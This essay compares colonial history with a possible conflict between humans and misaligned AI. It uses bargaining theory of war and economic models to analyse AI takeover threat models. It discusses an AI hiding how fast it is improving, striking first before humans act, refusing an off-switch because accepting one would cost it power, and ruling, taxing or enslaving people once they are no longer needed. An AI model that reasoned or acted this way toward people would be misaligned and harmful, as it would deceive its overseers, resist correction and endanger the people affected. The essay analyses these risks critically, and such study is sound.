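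Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might be able to take over without exotic weapons, using only better software for drones, hacking, intelligence and persuasion. He imagines a war between groups of people in which the side with AI advisers wins and the advisers become that side's real rulers. Cortés won in Mexico by joining an existing conflict, which makes this scenario more plausible than a war of all humans against all machines. His victory gives much less reason to think that a small lead in technology would be enough against people who stayed united.

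Humans today are no more united than the cities of central Mexico were, so their numbers alone would not make them hard for an AI to conquer. Tlaxcala's leaders had sensible reasons to accept Spanish help against the Aztecs, whom they had fought for decades. A government that accepts an AI's help against a rival should ask what the AI, or whoever controls it, could do once that rival is gone.

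## Why agreements fail when one side keeps getting stronger

After the Aztecs fell, Tlaxcala depended on Spain's goodwill. Anyone who makes a deal with a partner that is growing stronger takes a similar risk, because the partner may soon be able to ignore the terms. Political scientists have explained how expecting this can be enough to start a war, even when both sides would be better off at peace.

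As optimists point out, war is wasteful, so both sides can usually do better by negotiating. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that familiar explanations of war don't account for this. The lack of a world government may explain why nobody stopped a war, and hopes of gain may explain why each side was willing to fight, but neither explains why they failed to find a settlement that was better for both.

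### How much room there is for a deal

Suppose A and B have to divide resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*. The war destroys a share *d* of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) uses this version of the theory.

A expects *p*(1 − *d*) from a war, so it will refuse any smaller share. B wins with probability 1 − *p* and expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), so B will let A have anything up to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The bargaining range therefore runs

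from *p*(1 − *d*) to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

Subtracting the lower limit from the upper one leaves 1 − (1 − *d*), which is *d*, so the range is as wide as the share that war would destroy. If the odds are even and war destroys a fifth of the resources, A will accept 40% or more and B will concede up to 60%. If A's chance of winning rises to 90%, the range moves to between 72% and 92%, which is better for A but just as wide.

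This result assumes that both sides agree on the odds, can divide the resources however they like, and don't enjoy gambling. Fearon argues that rational leaders might still go to war because of private information, commitment problems or indivisible goods.

Private information can prevent an agreement. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and if both are too confident, there may be no division that satisfies them, as with the AIs and humans whose estimated chances of winning added up to 149%. They could try sharing what they know, but both have reasons to bluff and to keep secrets. Before the two countries went to war in 1904, Russia badly underrated Japan's forces. Japan could not simply announce how good its army was, because the Russians had no reason to believe the claim, and revealing its plans would have made winning harder.

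Fearon finds indivisible goods the least convincing of the three explanations for war. Only one prince can sit on a throne, but the other side could take money or land instead, or the two could draw lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done for construction contracts. Powell argues that both sides should prefer a lottery with the same odds as a war, because it gives them the same chance of winning without the destruction. But the loser might reject the result and fight anyway. Powell therefore counts indivisible goods as another commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer to war fails because one of them cannot commit to keeping it.

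He also thinks scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war. Of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the two sides had usually learned a lot about each other's strength. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it grew more certain of what he wanted.

### A promise the rising side cannot make

A power shift, meaning a change over time in each side's chance of winning a war, can create a commitment problem even if nobody is bluffing. Suppose two sides are competing for resources worth 1 in each of two periods, and war destroys a tenth of whatever they fight over. The declining side has a 90% chance of winning today. The winner of a war today keeps what is left of both periods' resources, so fighting now is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62 to the declining side.

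To keep the peace, the rising side can give up everything today, which is worth 1. Tomorrow it will be stronger and will offer only what the declining side could then expect from a war.

| | Chance falls to 10% | Chance falls to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| **Fighting today** | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| **Most it can get today in a deal** | 1 | 1 |
| **What it will get tomorrow** | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
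| **Best deal in total** | 1.09 | 1.72 |
| **Result** | War | Peace |

The declining side fights if it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 69%. This would be a preventive war, which a side starts before its rival grows stronger.

Both sides could do better than by fighting. If the declining side took everything today and 0.7 tomorrow, it would get 1.7 in total and leave the rising side 0.3. The rising side should gladly accept this today, because it would expect only 0.18 from a war. But by tomorrow it could expect 0.81 from a war and would no longer settle for 0.3. The declining side can foresee this, so a promise to accept 0.3 is worthless to it.

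The example assumes that both sides know the odds and how they will change, value tomorrow as much as today, and care only about the average result. It also assumes that the rising side can't use tomorrow's gains to offer more today, and that it sets tomorrow's terms. If the declining side could make the final offer instead, it would get 0.19 tomorrow rather than 0.09, but it would still choose to fight.

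How much war destroys matters much more. Powell considers two sides who will deal with each other indefinitely and care almost as much about the distant future as about the present. If the odds of winning a war shift once and then stay fixed, the declining side will fight whenever the drop in its chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − *d*, is greater than *d*, where *d* is the share of resources that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the resources, a drop of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If war destroys half, no drop is large enough. So weapons that make conquest less destructive also make preventive war more tempting.

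Powell attributes these failures to shifts in power that are both large and rapid. When power shifts slowly, much of the declining side's loss comes in later years, which it cares less about, and the rising side has time to make up for the loss with concessions. A slow shift reassures a very patient side less, because it cares about the later years as well.

Fearon emphasizes that the declining side in his model fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival can dictate terms, not a later attack. He illustrates this with 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have promised not to press its advantage in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doesn't think it caused the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped that Russia would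 back down.

He also points out that a rising power may have good reason to limit its own growth, since this could prevent an attack. European states sometimes let their rivals take some territory to make up for their own gains. Limiting growth requires a government that can control how fast the power grows, and colonies seldom had one.

### The Powhatan attack of 1622

In Virginia, the English colony at Jamestown grew stronger as Tsenacommacah, an alliance of Native peoples whom the English called the Powhatans, declined. The two fought from 1609 to 1614 and then made peace. At that point the Powhatans still far outnumbered the English and seem to have welcomed a small trading settlement.

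Tobacco changed this because it exhausted the soil within a few years, so planters kept needing new fields. The Virginia Company, which ran the colony, sent 3,570 people there between 1619 and 1621. Many soon died of disease, but the colony's population still quadrupled. On 22 March 1622, Powhatan warriors under Opechancanough visited English homes along the James River, as if to trade or share breakfast, and killed 347 people, nearly a quarter of the colonists.

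The most detailed surviving account is Edward Waterhouse's *A Declaration of the State of the Colony and Affaires in Virginia*, which the Company published that same year. In a passage that a textbook reprints in *Opechancanough's 1622 Uprising in Virginia*, he blames the Devil, but also the Powhatans' daily fear that the English, "by our growing continually upon them, would dispossesse them of this Country", as the Spanish had done in the West Indies. This is a clear statement of the motive for a preventive war, though it comes from an enemy. Waterhouse was a Company secretary who compiled his account from letters and wanted to justify taking Powhatan land. But his report of their fear is more credible because it gives them a more sympathetic motive than the Devil's influence.

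Historians disagree about what Opechancanough wanted. James Horn argues in *Time* that he meant to drive the English out and never seriously considered living beside them or confining them to a few places. Horn believes Opechancanough had spent ten years in Spain and its American colonies when young, and had learned there what to expect from Europeans. According to Virtual Jamestown's short biography, *Opechancanough (d. 1646)*, he probably wanted either to confine the colonists to a small area or to make them leave. Dylan Ruediger says in the introduction to his 2017 edition of Waterhouse that there is no firm evidence about the motive.

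Greg O'Brien, in the encyclopedia entry *Jamestown*, thinks the attack was a warning to the English to respect Powhatan authority and stay near their original settlement. He says Opechancanough concentrated on outlying settlements and sent a messenger to warn Jamestown. In Waterhouse's account, the warning came instead from a Native man who lived with a colonist and revealed the plan after his brother urged him to kill his host. O'Brien also lists causes that had little to do with a power shift, including epidemics, English pressure on the Powhatans to hand over their children for schooling, and the killing of a prominent warrior two weeks before the attack.

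If the Powhatans aimed to confine the English, their attack was closer to a violent attempt to renegotiate than to the winner-take-all war of the worked example. A preventive motive could still explain the timing, because the Powhatans had no other obvious way to stop the colony from growing. Both sides had sworn to a peace treaty only months before and fixed a brass copy to an oak tree. But a believable promise would have had to limit the number of ships, and the Company's business depended on bringing in more settlers.

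The Powhatans were right to expect their position to weaken. War and disease reduced them from about 25,000 people in 1607 to a few thousand by the 1630s, according to O'Brien. When Opechancanough attacked again in 1644, his warriors killed more than 400 colonists. According to Virtual Jamestown, this was a much smaller share of the colony's population than in the earlier attack, and daily life soon returned to normal for most of the other colonists. Opechancanough was captured and shot dead in 1646, and the surviving Powhatans had to acknowledge the English king. Before King Philip's War began in New England in 1675, Native leaders there could also see that English power was growing while their own declined, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *King Philip's War*.

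Opechancanough was right about the trend, but his attack in 1622 failed. Horn thinks his resistance delayed English expansion, but it also gave the colonists an excuse to take more. Waterhouse wrote that the English had previously held only waste ground and land they had bought, and could now seize the Powhatans' cleared fields by right of war. A failed preventive attack can lead the side that is growing stronger to drop whatever restraint it had shown.

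### Humans as the declining side

With AI, humans would be in the Powhatans' position. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining theory to AIs whose goals conflict with ours and who have about as much power as we do. He expects war between humans and such AIs to be relatively likely, even if both sides act rationally.

One reason Goldstein gives is that people would find it hard to judge an AI's strength. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war. Humans and AIs have never fought a war that people could learn from, the fighting might be mostly digital, and even an AI's developers understand little of how it reaches its goals. Goldstein also expects many people to be overconfident. Someone who thinks of AIs as obedient tools will put the chance of defeating them at 100% and see no reason to negotiate.

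Goldstein recognizes that the two sides need not disagree about strength just because it is hard to measure, since both might be equally unsure, but argues that humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently. That is plausible, but it departs from strict rationality as Fearon defines it, because perfectly rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. The stronger argument is that humans and AIs would each have secrets, and uncertainty about strength would make it easier for either side to bluff.

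His argument about power shifts is more worrying. AI systems have improved fairly predictably as developers trained them with more data and computing power, but particular abilities have sometimes appeared suddenly. AIs that help to build better AIs could speed up progress further. A government that expected to lose control within a few years would have the same reason as any declining side to act while it still could, and an AI that foresaw this might strike first. The AI might also hide how fast it was improving, which would add an information problem to the commitment problem.

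Some compromises would themselves shift power. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to give Stalin a few small islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared he would use them to demand more. Goldstein thinks a deal about an off-switch would face the same problem, because an AI that accepted an off-switch would have much less power to resist the next human demand. Humans would likewise lose some power if they let an AI improve itself, even within limits.

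He also worries that any war would be hard to limit. Armies often spare each other's cities or avoid certain weapons because both sides recognize the same boundary and have something similar to lose. These boundaries are focal points, like the property rules that Assadi hopes AIs will respect. Goldstein describes the choice with a simple game, in which the first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AIs':

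| | AIs fight without limits | AIs hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans fight without limits** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Humans hold back** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but holding back is worthwhile for one side only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies can expect restraint from each other because there is precedent for it and because both have civilians to protect. AIs might have no civilians, no cities and no fear of germs. Their data centres might also be in human cities, so attacking the data centres could kill many people.

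### Goldstein's proposals

To reduce the information problem, Goldstein wants better tests of AI abilities, more research on how AIs work internally, and war games. To slow the power shift, he suggests capping the growth of AI abilities and restricting the use of AIs to improve AIs. He would create focal points by separating civilian from military AIs and perhaps by giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica. Borrowing an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, he adds that governments could publish "price lists" showing which computer cluster humans would destroy if AIs destroyed a particular city. He also favours giving AIs the property and contract rights that he and Salib have proposed. Because democracies rarely fight each other, he would let AIs take part in democratic institutions too.

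Some of these ideas work against each other. A territory would give AIs a base and property would give them resources, so both would shift power toward AIs. He suggests tying AIs to existing countries so that they don't unite against humans, but an AI state might unite them. The cap follows most directly from the theory, since it limits the growth that makes promises unreliable. It resembles a limit on ships to Virginia and would face similar resistance from companies that profit from growth.

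*Freeing Thucydides* is more hopeful about commitment. It suggests that AIs which leaders already trust to run critical functions could negotiate agreements and perhaps enforce them. It adds that such an agreement need not be perfectly trustworthy, as long as it is better than a pre-emptive war or falling decisively behind within months. This might help rival governments, but it would help less in a conflict between humans and AIs, because people would be unsure whether to trust the enforcer.

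Goldstein limits his argument to AIs that are roughly a match for humanity. He says that strategic models of conflict do not apply to people who step on anthills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows. An AI so far ahead of humans that it would lose nothing in a war would have no need to bargain, so the theory is not reassuring about the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

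### Peace on the stronger side's terms

Barnett is much more optimistic about negotiation. He accepts the usual explanations for why rational parties go to war (uncertainty about strength, commitment problems and indivisible goods), but sees no good reason to think they will apply between humans and AIs. He argues that a settlement is more likely than a war of extermination, but doesn't claim it is guaranteed.

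A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum considered each of these causes and did not see indivisible goods as a serious problem either. An AI could demonstrate its strength, but a convincing demonstration might do great harm or give away a military advantage. Commitment seemed an even harder problem. If an AI's abilities and resources keep growing, it will have less to lose each year by breaking its word. The critic thought humans might be able to protect a deal with a device that destroys valuable resources if the AI cheats, but was unsure whether this would work. The critic also doubted that humanity would behave like a single rational party.

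These are fair objections to Barnett's confidence, but the critic's main argument would hold even if he were right about all three causes. A rational AI need never offer humans more than fighting them would cost it. The bargaining range shows how little that might be:

| Humans' chance of winning | Share that war destroys | Least humans would accept | Most the AI would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
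| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 19% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.9% | 10.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

The last column shows the most that humans could get, and an AI that could make a final offer would give only the share in the column before it. Suppose humans had a 1% chance of winning but could ensure that a war destroyed half of everything. The AI would then concede up to 50.5% to avoid war. But the least that humans would accept would fall to 0.5%, because they would suffer from the destruction too. The threat would help only if humans could bargain well and the AI believed they would carry it out. The critic doubts that even every nuclear weapon on Earth would be enough against AIs that had spread too widely for anyone to switch off.

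Barnett has suggested, as an illustration and not a prediction, that people might live well on as little as 0.01% of all resources. If the economy grew a million times larger, that share would be a hundred times today's entire economy. The critic replies that people first have to get through the early years, when resources are still scarce and most useful to an expanding AI. At the population density of Bangladesh, today's population would need roughly 4% of the world's land just to live on (the critic says over 5%), and farming currently uses about a third.

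Even without a shift in power, the stronger side may go to war because keeping the peace is expensive. Powell describes how a state that must keep up an army forever to deter an enemy may decide that it is cheaper to fight once and remove the threat. An AI that had to guard itself against humans indefinitely might reach the same conclusion. Humans could reduce the AI's need for defenses by disarming, but then they would have less to bargain with.

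Barnett told the critic that if transformative AI arrives this century, he sees around a 5% chance that misaligned AI will directly cause human extinction. The critic thinks that is a large risk to take for a settlement that might leave most people worse off than they are now, and so doesn't accept that the likelihood of negotiation is a reason to build AI faster.

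## Whether the stronger side needs the weaker

An AI that could easily win a war against people might still leave them alone if it needed them. Colonizers usually needed the people they met, at least at first, because they were human too and had to eat, find their way and make themselves understood in unfamiliar places. The colonists at Jamestown lived for long stretches on Powhatan corn. Cortés spoke to the Aztecs through Malintzin, a Nahua woman whom a Maya town had given him as a slave. Fur traders in Canada married Native women, who interpreted for them, made their snowshoes and linked them to families of hunters.

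Because of these needs, colonizers both traded with native peoples and competed with them. When the Powhatans would not sell corn, the English sometimes took it by force, and later they wanted the fields as well. An AI would need neither corn nor fields, so it would lack one of the settlers' reasons for conflict and several of the traders' reasons for peace.

### Places where Europeans could not live

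Smallpox helped the Spanish in the Americas, but in West Africa disease killed many Europeans. According to *The White Man's Grave* (Curtin 1961), between 300 and 700 of every thousand newcomers in the late eighteenth century died within a year, mostly of malaria or yellow fever. Most African adults had acquired resistance through childhood infections, which also caused very high infant mortality. Among British enlisted soldiers on the coast from 1819 to 1836, the death rate averaged 483 per thousand a year. Doctors made things worse by giving feverish patients large doses of mercury and sometimes draining more than half their blood.

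Few Europeans could therefore settle. In 1792, 269 colonists left England for Bulama Island, off what is now Guinea-Bissau, and by the end of the next year all but nine had died or deserted. In 1830 the British government decided to withdraw as many Europeans as it could from Sierra Leone and eventually give their posts to men of African descent, though it never fully did so. Disease protected Africans' land, but it did much less to protect the people, because Europeans could stay near the coast and buy captives there. They shipped more than 12 million people across the Atlantic.

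The protection weakened in the 1840s, when British naval doctors gave up heavy bleeding and began prescribing regular doses of quinine to prevent malaria. An expedition up the Niger in 1841–42 had lost 35% of its Europeans, but one that went further in 1854 lost none. Curtin estimates that the new practices cut European deaths on shore by at least half, although nobody yet knew that mosquitoes carried malaria. He calls them a "permissive factor" in the later European scramble for Africa, meaning they made conquest easier but were not the reason for it.

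West Africans had done nothing to bring this about. A discovery by the stronger side had removed one of their defences, and something similar could happen to people who are safe only because AI cannot yet do their work.

### Settlers who survived and settlers who did not

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, argue that settlers' death rates shaped the kind of colony Europeans built. Where settlers survived, they came in large numbers and demanded courts, elected assemblies and secure property. Where death rates were high, colonial powers set up "extractive states", which sent wealth home and put few limits on officials. The paper also argues that these institutions outlasted colonial rule and explain much of the difference in income between former colonies today. It estimates settlers' death rates in 64 countries from records of soldiers,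 sailors and bishops.

| Settler deaths per thousand a year | Average European share of population, 1900 | Average protection against expropriation, 1985–1995 (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 32% | 7.9 |
| 65 to 78 | 26% | 6.5 |
| 78 to 280 | 8% | 6.0 |
| 280 or more | 0.5% | 5.9 |

Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, in the top row, score high on protecting property today, but settlers built those protections for themselves, largely on land that the original inhabitants had lost. In most of West Africa, farmers paid colonial taxes and often did forced labour, but they kept most of their land and remained the great majority. Colonial rulers exploited the people they needed as workers, while settlers tended to push out people they did not need. This pattern is rough, since settlers in Kenya and South Africa both took people's land and used their labour.

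David Albouy published the main criticism in 2012. He argued that 36 of the 64 countries had been assigned death rates from other countries, and that the study mixed soldiers on campaign, who die at higher rates, with people living in ordinary conditions. After he corrected for this, the link between settler deaths and modern institutions became unreliable. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) replied that he had dropped almost 60% of their sample, including all of Latin America, and had classified the campaigns inconsistently. The three won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024. That year a post on a statistics blog, *Controversy over recently honored claims*, reported a colleague's view that many economists still distrusted the data.

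The dispute is mainly about whether institutions explain incomes today. It casts less doubt on the simpler claim that Europeans avoided settling where they expected to die, since Europeans often gave that reason themselves. In the 1780s a British committee rejected an island in the Gambia River as a home for convicts because it expected too many to die there, and the government sent them to Australia instead. Large enough profits could outweigh the danger, though, and many Europeans moved to the Caribbean despite its fevers.

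### What an AI might leave people

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) asks how much an AI that ruled people and lived off their work would let them keep. He imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and wants to make paperclips, for which it needs zinc that people own, and he works through four situations.

| What people can do | The AI's payoffs, from best to worst | When people avoid the worst |
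|---|---|---|
| Punish the AI | Steal and get away with it; trade; steal and pay the penalty | Punishing costs them less than the theft |
| Leave for a rival AI | Steal; skim; take what is left once people have gone; trade | The AI is patient enough to skim |
| Neither, but one AI expects to rule them for a long time | Steal; tax; take what little people make after losing everything; trade | The AI is patient enough to tax |
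| Keep little in store, facing an AI with one chance to take it | Steal a full store; trade; ignore people; steal a nearly empty store | The AI pays in advance, or leaves them alone |

Punishment could mean a fine, less electricity or a limit on computing power. People lose *H* if they let a theft go, and *C* if they take the zinc back and punish the AI. If *C* is smaller than *H*, the AI knows people will punish a theft, so it buys the zinc. If *C* is larger, people will put up with the theft.

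When the AI is too strong to punish, people may still be able to move some of their production to the territory of a rival that takes less. Suppose the local AI gains *S* in the round when it steals everything, and only *s* in each later round because people have left. If it skims, it gains a moderate *T* every round and they stay. Its discount factor, *δ*, is the value it puts now on receiving one unit in the next round. It skims if

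*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, the AI skims if it values the next round at least half as much as this one.

People ruled by a single dominant AI have nowhere else to go, but the AI still has a reason not to take everything, because it has a stake in what they produce. The economist Mancur Olson called this an encompassing interest. People who have lost everything have little reason to produce more, so theft again cuts the AI's later income to *s*. The same formula applies, with *T* now standing for a tax. Thompson expects such an AI to be patient because it can restore itself from backups and has no natural lifespan. He calls it a "rational autocrat" and says that even if it enslaved people, it would give them food, education and medical care whenever that raised their output enough.

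An AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has produced. This limits even an AI with no long-term stake, which looks the most dangerous because it can steal once and move on. If people produce only enough to live on, the AI must either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they will deliver later. It will pay if the later delivery, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much to it as ignoring them. For example, if trade is worth 5 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 4, it will pay only if it values later delivery at least 80% as much as immediate delivery.

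Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot credibly punish the AI, they have no way to leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

This is less comforting than it sounds, because people could avoid the worst outcome and still be enslaved. In the two middle situations the AI never pays for anything, because Thompson assumes it gains more from theft than from trade, even though little is left after a theft. He also says people's position gets worse at each step, but his own payoffs give them the full gains from trade when the AI pays in advance, which is better than being taxed by the lone ruler.

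A long-lived AI won't necessarily be patient either, because it also has to care about the future and expect people to remain useful in it. If it values the next round at 99% of this one but thinks there is a 50% chance that machines will have replaced people by then, its effective discount factor is 0.495. That is just low enough for it to steal in the example above.

### Paying bandits in advance

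Thompson took the idea of payment in advance from a historical case studied in *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007). In the second half of the nineteenth century, caravans travelled inland from the Angolan coast to obtain ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people, and some had thousands. The caravans controlled the supply of guns to the interior and could raid a village and leave before anyone caught them. The villagers could not easily move away, and refusing to deal with a caravan that had robbed them would not stop it from robbing them again.

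Many villages kept little worth stealing. Villagers did not gather rubber or hunt elephants for ivory until a trader had paid them, usually with cloth, alcohol or tobacco that they would soon use up. The German traveller Paul Pogge wrote that traders then waited months or years for their goods. A trader who was owed rubber also had a reason to keep the villagers alive and protect them from other caravans.

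The method worked badly when the traders wanted people or cattle, which a village could not leave in the forest. Leeson finds few mentions of caravans paying in advance in the first half of the century, when they mostly sought slaves. He finds many after Portugal banned the Angolan slave trade in 1836 and ivory, wax and rubber became more important. Villages with valuable herds or slaves asked for tribute before they would trade. Caravans that planned to rob them would not pay it, but tribute from honest caravans helped to cover the losses. Chiefs could also refuse to provide guides, or keep the only canoe on their side of a river.

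The timing supports Leeson, though his evidence comes from about 20 European travellers, not villagers. People facing weeks of work in the forest might have asked for payment first even if they feared nobody. Debt was also dangerous. The explorer David Livingstone recorded that a trader took ten men and ten goats from a chief who could not repay him.

The caravans also could not easily have hunted the elephants or found the rubber themselves, whereas an AI with good enough robots could mine its own zinc. Much of what it might want from people, such as power stations and finished chips, already exists and, like a herd of cattle, is hard to hide.

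### A lone owner in the Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium held the Congo Free State as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908, which makes him a good test of Thompson's lone ruler. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) describes how he claimed all the land and raw materials for his state in 1891 and 1892, then granted large areas to private companies. The pneumatic tyre had just created a huge demand for rubber. In the concessions of two companies, Abir and Anversoise, European agents earned more when they collected more rubber, and they had soldiers and militias to help them. The agents made village chiefs enforce rubber quotas, and killed and replaced chiefs who refused.

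Abir at first demanded four kilograms of dry rubber from each man every fortnight, and its guards might hold his family hostage until he delivered it. Leopold's state ordered the company to plant new vines or trees. Cutting up the vines destroyed them, and the company banned it, but men who feared punishment for falling short did it anyway because it was quicker. Around one post, collectors used up every vine within ten kilometres in eighteen months. *Blood Rubber* (Lowes and Montero 2016), an earlier version of the study, notes that the quotas became harder to fill as rubber grew scarce. By 1904 Abir's profits were falling, and in 1906 the state took back control of the concession.

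Lowes and Montero cite an estimate that 10 million people, about half the population, died between 1880 and 1920. Nobody had taken a census, and other estimates are much lower. Disease and famine caused much of the death toll. The damage was lasting, and people from the former concessions still have less schooling, less wealth and worse health than people from just outside them.

Leopold owned the whole colony but did not protect the people who produced his income, partly because he never went there and the men who ran it did not share his long-term stake. An Abir agent's contract normally lasted three years. One agent earned 16,800 francs in commission in 1903, when the basic salary was about 2,000.

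Leopold also had reasons to hurry. He had borrowed heavily, and an 1890 agreement gave Belgium the right to annex the colony after ten years. The historian Adam Hochschild argues that Leopold also wanted to sell as much wild rubber as possible before new plantations elsewhere brought the price down. He was impatient in Thompson's terms, so the Congo doesn't refute the formula. It does show that a ruler who owns everything can still be impatient, and can get rich while ruining the population.

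A superintelligence might control its agents better than Leopold did, perhaps by using copies of itself that shared its goals. But if it expected robots to replace human workers soon, it would have the same reason to hurry as a seller of wild rubber who expected competition from plantations.

Hostage-taking is also a problem for the idea of payment in advance. The villagers Leeson describes could leave rubber in the forest because the caravans moved on, but Abir's guards lived in the villages and could force people to fetch it. An AI that could watch people constantly and threaten them would be more like those guards than like a passing caravan.

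The Belgian state took over the Congo in 1908 and planned to stay, so it was closer to Thompson's patient autocrat. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a calculation that taxes on Africans there approached 60% of their income in the 1920s and 1930s, which suggests how much such an autocrat might take.

### What AI still needs people for

All of these restraints except punishment depend on people making something that the AI wants and is better off getting from them than making itself. Thompson uses comparative advantage to argue that this could happen, since an AI might have better uses for its computing power, such as interstellar engineering, and leave the zinc to people. But he doesn't count the land and energy that the AI would have to give up for people to live on. People stopped using working horses because keeping them required a similar sacrifice.

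Better robots would raise *s*, the AI's income after it has robbed people. In the earlier example, if *s* rises from 2 to 5, the AI will tax people rather than rob them only if it values the next round at least 80% as much as this one, up from 50%. Once *s* reaches 6, the same as the tax, the AI robs them however patient it is. Until then, a patient AI might behave well only because it is waiting for better robots.

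Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them, and that they might pay it to reduce any accidental harm it did them. But it is hard to see what people could pay with if the AI needs nothing from them.

No AI is close to that kind of independence in late 2026. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and they all depend on machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts. People mine the metals, run the power grids, build the data centres and replace what breaks. When Meta trained a large model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, an unexpected problem, usually a hardware fault, interrupted training about every three hours. Software handled nearly all the restarts, but it could not replace a broken chip. If everyone stopped working tomorrow, most data centres would probably lose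 power within days or weeks.

AI has taken over far more of the work that people do on a screen than of their physical work. It writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and helps to design chips. Factories had more than four million industrial robots by 2024, but most repeat set movements in spaces that people have arranged for them. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, and companies are trying out humanoid robots on jobs such as moving boxes and parts. Robots cannot yet build and repair a chip factory or a power station, or make more robots from raw materials, without people.

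For now, *s* is close to zero, and an AI that wiped people out would soon stop running. How long that lasts depends less on how clever AI becomes than on how much of its supply chain machines can operate alone. Companies today have strong commercial reasons to build robots that can do people's jobs, whereas Leeson's villagers were not training anyone to replace them. People would also find it harder to withhold what AI needs. A village could protect itself by leaving its own rubber in the forest, but a chipmaker that stopped selling would lose its customers to a competitor.

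## Whether AI would want the land and energy people use

An AI that no longer needed people might still leave them in peace if it had no use for anything they owned. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that colonial conquest came from scarcity and competition for territory, not just from better weapons, and that AI does not compete with people for territory or food. If that is right, AI would lack the settlers' main motive for dispossessing people.

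In colonial history, settlers wanted the inhabitants' land, while a trading post needed little more than a harbour and a warehouse. The Dutch East India Company tried both kinds of colony at the Cape of Good Hope. In 1652 it set up a station to supply passing ships, and bought cattle from the local herders, the Khoekhoe. In 1657 it began giving some of its former employees land to farm on what had been Khoekhoe pasture. By 1659 the Khoekhoe and the colony were at war.

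The hopeful argument also requires AI to go on having no use for the land, and newcomers' needs can change quickly.

### Gold in California

Spanish and Mexican colonists in California lived mostly near the coast. Their diseases and raids reached the peoples of the Sierra Nevada foothills, but few outsiders wanted to live there. Then, in January 1848, a carpenter found gold at a sawmill on the American River.

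At first Native people shared in the work. That summer the military governor, Richard Mason, estimated that about 4,000 people were mining, more than half of them Native. Some worked for ranchers, and others traded gold for blankets, cloth and food. But in 1849 tens of thousands of newcomers arrived, and they could dig for themselves. They saw Native miners as competition and drove most of them out.

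California had roughly 150,000 Native people and 14,000 others in 1848. By 1860 it had perhaps 35,000 Native people and 360,000 others. Disease and hunger caused many of the deaths, and Madley estimates that non-Native people killed between 9,000 and 16,000 Native Californians from 1846 to 1873.

Native people lived on salmon and seeds, which the miners did not want. But mud from the diggings ruined salmon streams, and the newcomers' livestock ate the plants whose seeds people gathered. When hungry people killed cattle, settlers took revenge on whole villages. An AI could likewise ruin people's food supply while wanting something else from the same place.

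The comparison with gold is too pessimistic in one respect. Miners had to go where the gold was, but an AI that wanted energy might be able to avoid the places where people live, because sunlight falls everywhere. Whether it would avoid them depends on how much energy it wanted.

### What data centres use today

AI runs on chips, which take minerals to make and large amounts of electricity to run, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* says that by 2027 a refrigerator-sized rack of AI servers could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

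The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. The whole world used 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026). The most recent global estimates for land and water come from *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (2026), by Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues at United Nations University. It starts from a slightly lower figure for electricity, 448 TWh.

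| | Data centres in 2025 | Projection for 2030 | Share of world total in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Electricity** | 485 TWh | 950 TWh | 1.7% |
| **Land for generating it** | 6,900 km² | 14,500 km² | 0.005% of all land |
| **Water for generating it** | 4.5 trillion litres | 9.3 trillion litres | About 0.1% of the fresh water people withdraw |

These figures cover all data centres. Aczel and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the electricity to AI, which would be roughly 0.3% of the world's total. But one of the researchers told the Canadian radio station CJWW that the table's water figure excludes water for cooling the computers, and its land figure excludes the sites themselves.

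Data centre sites are small compared with the solar farms that would be needed to power them. The research group Epoch AI used satellite images to measure OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 3.5 square kilometres. Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, will be one of the largest, on a site five miles long and a mile wide (about 13 square kilometres). Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026) reports that it will have a capacity of 5 gigawatts by about 2032 and draw on ten new gas plants. Running constantly at that capacity, it would use about 44 TWh a year, more than Ireland does. Solar farms to supply that much would cover about 500 square kilometres, nearly forty times the area of the site.

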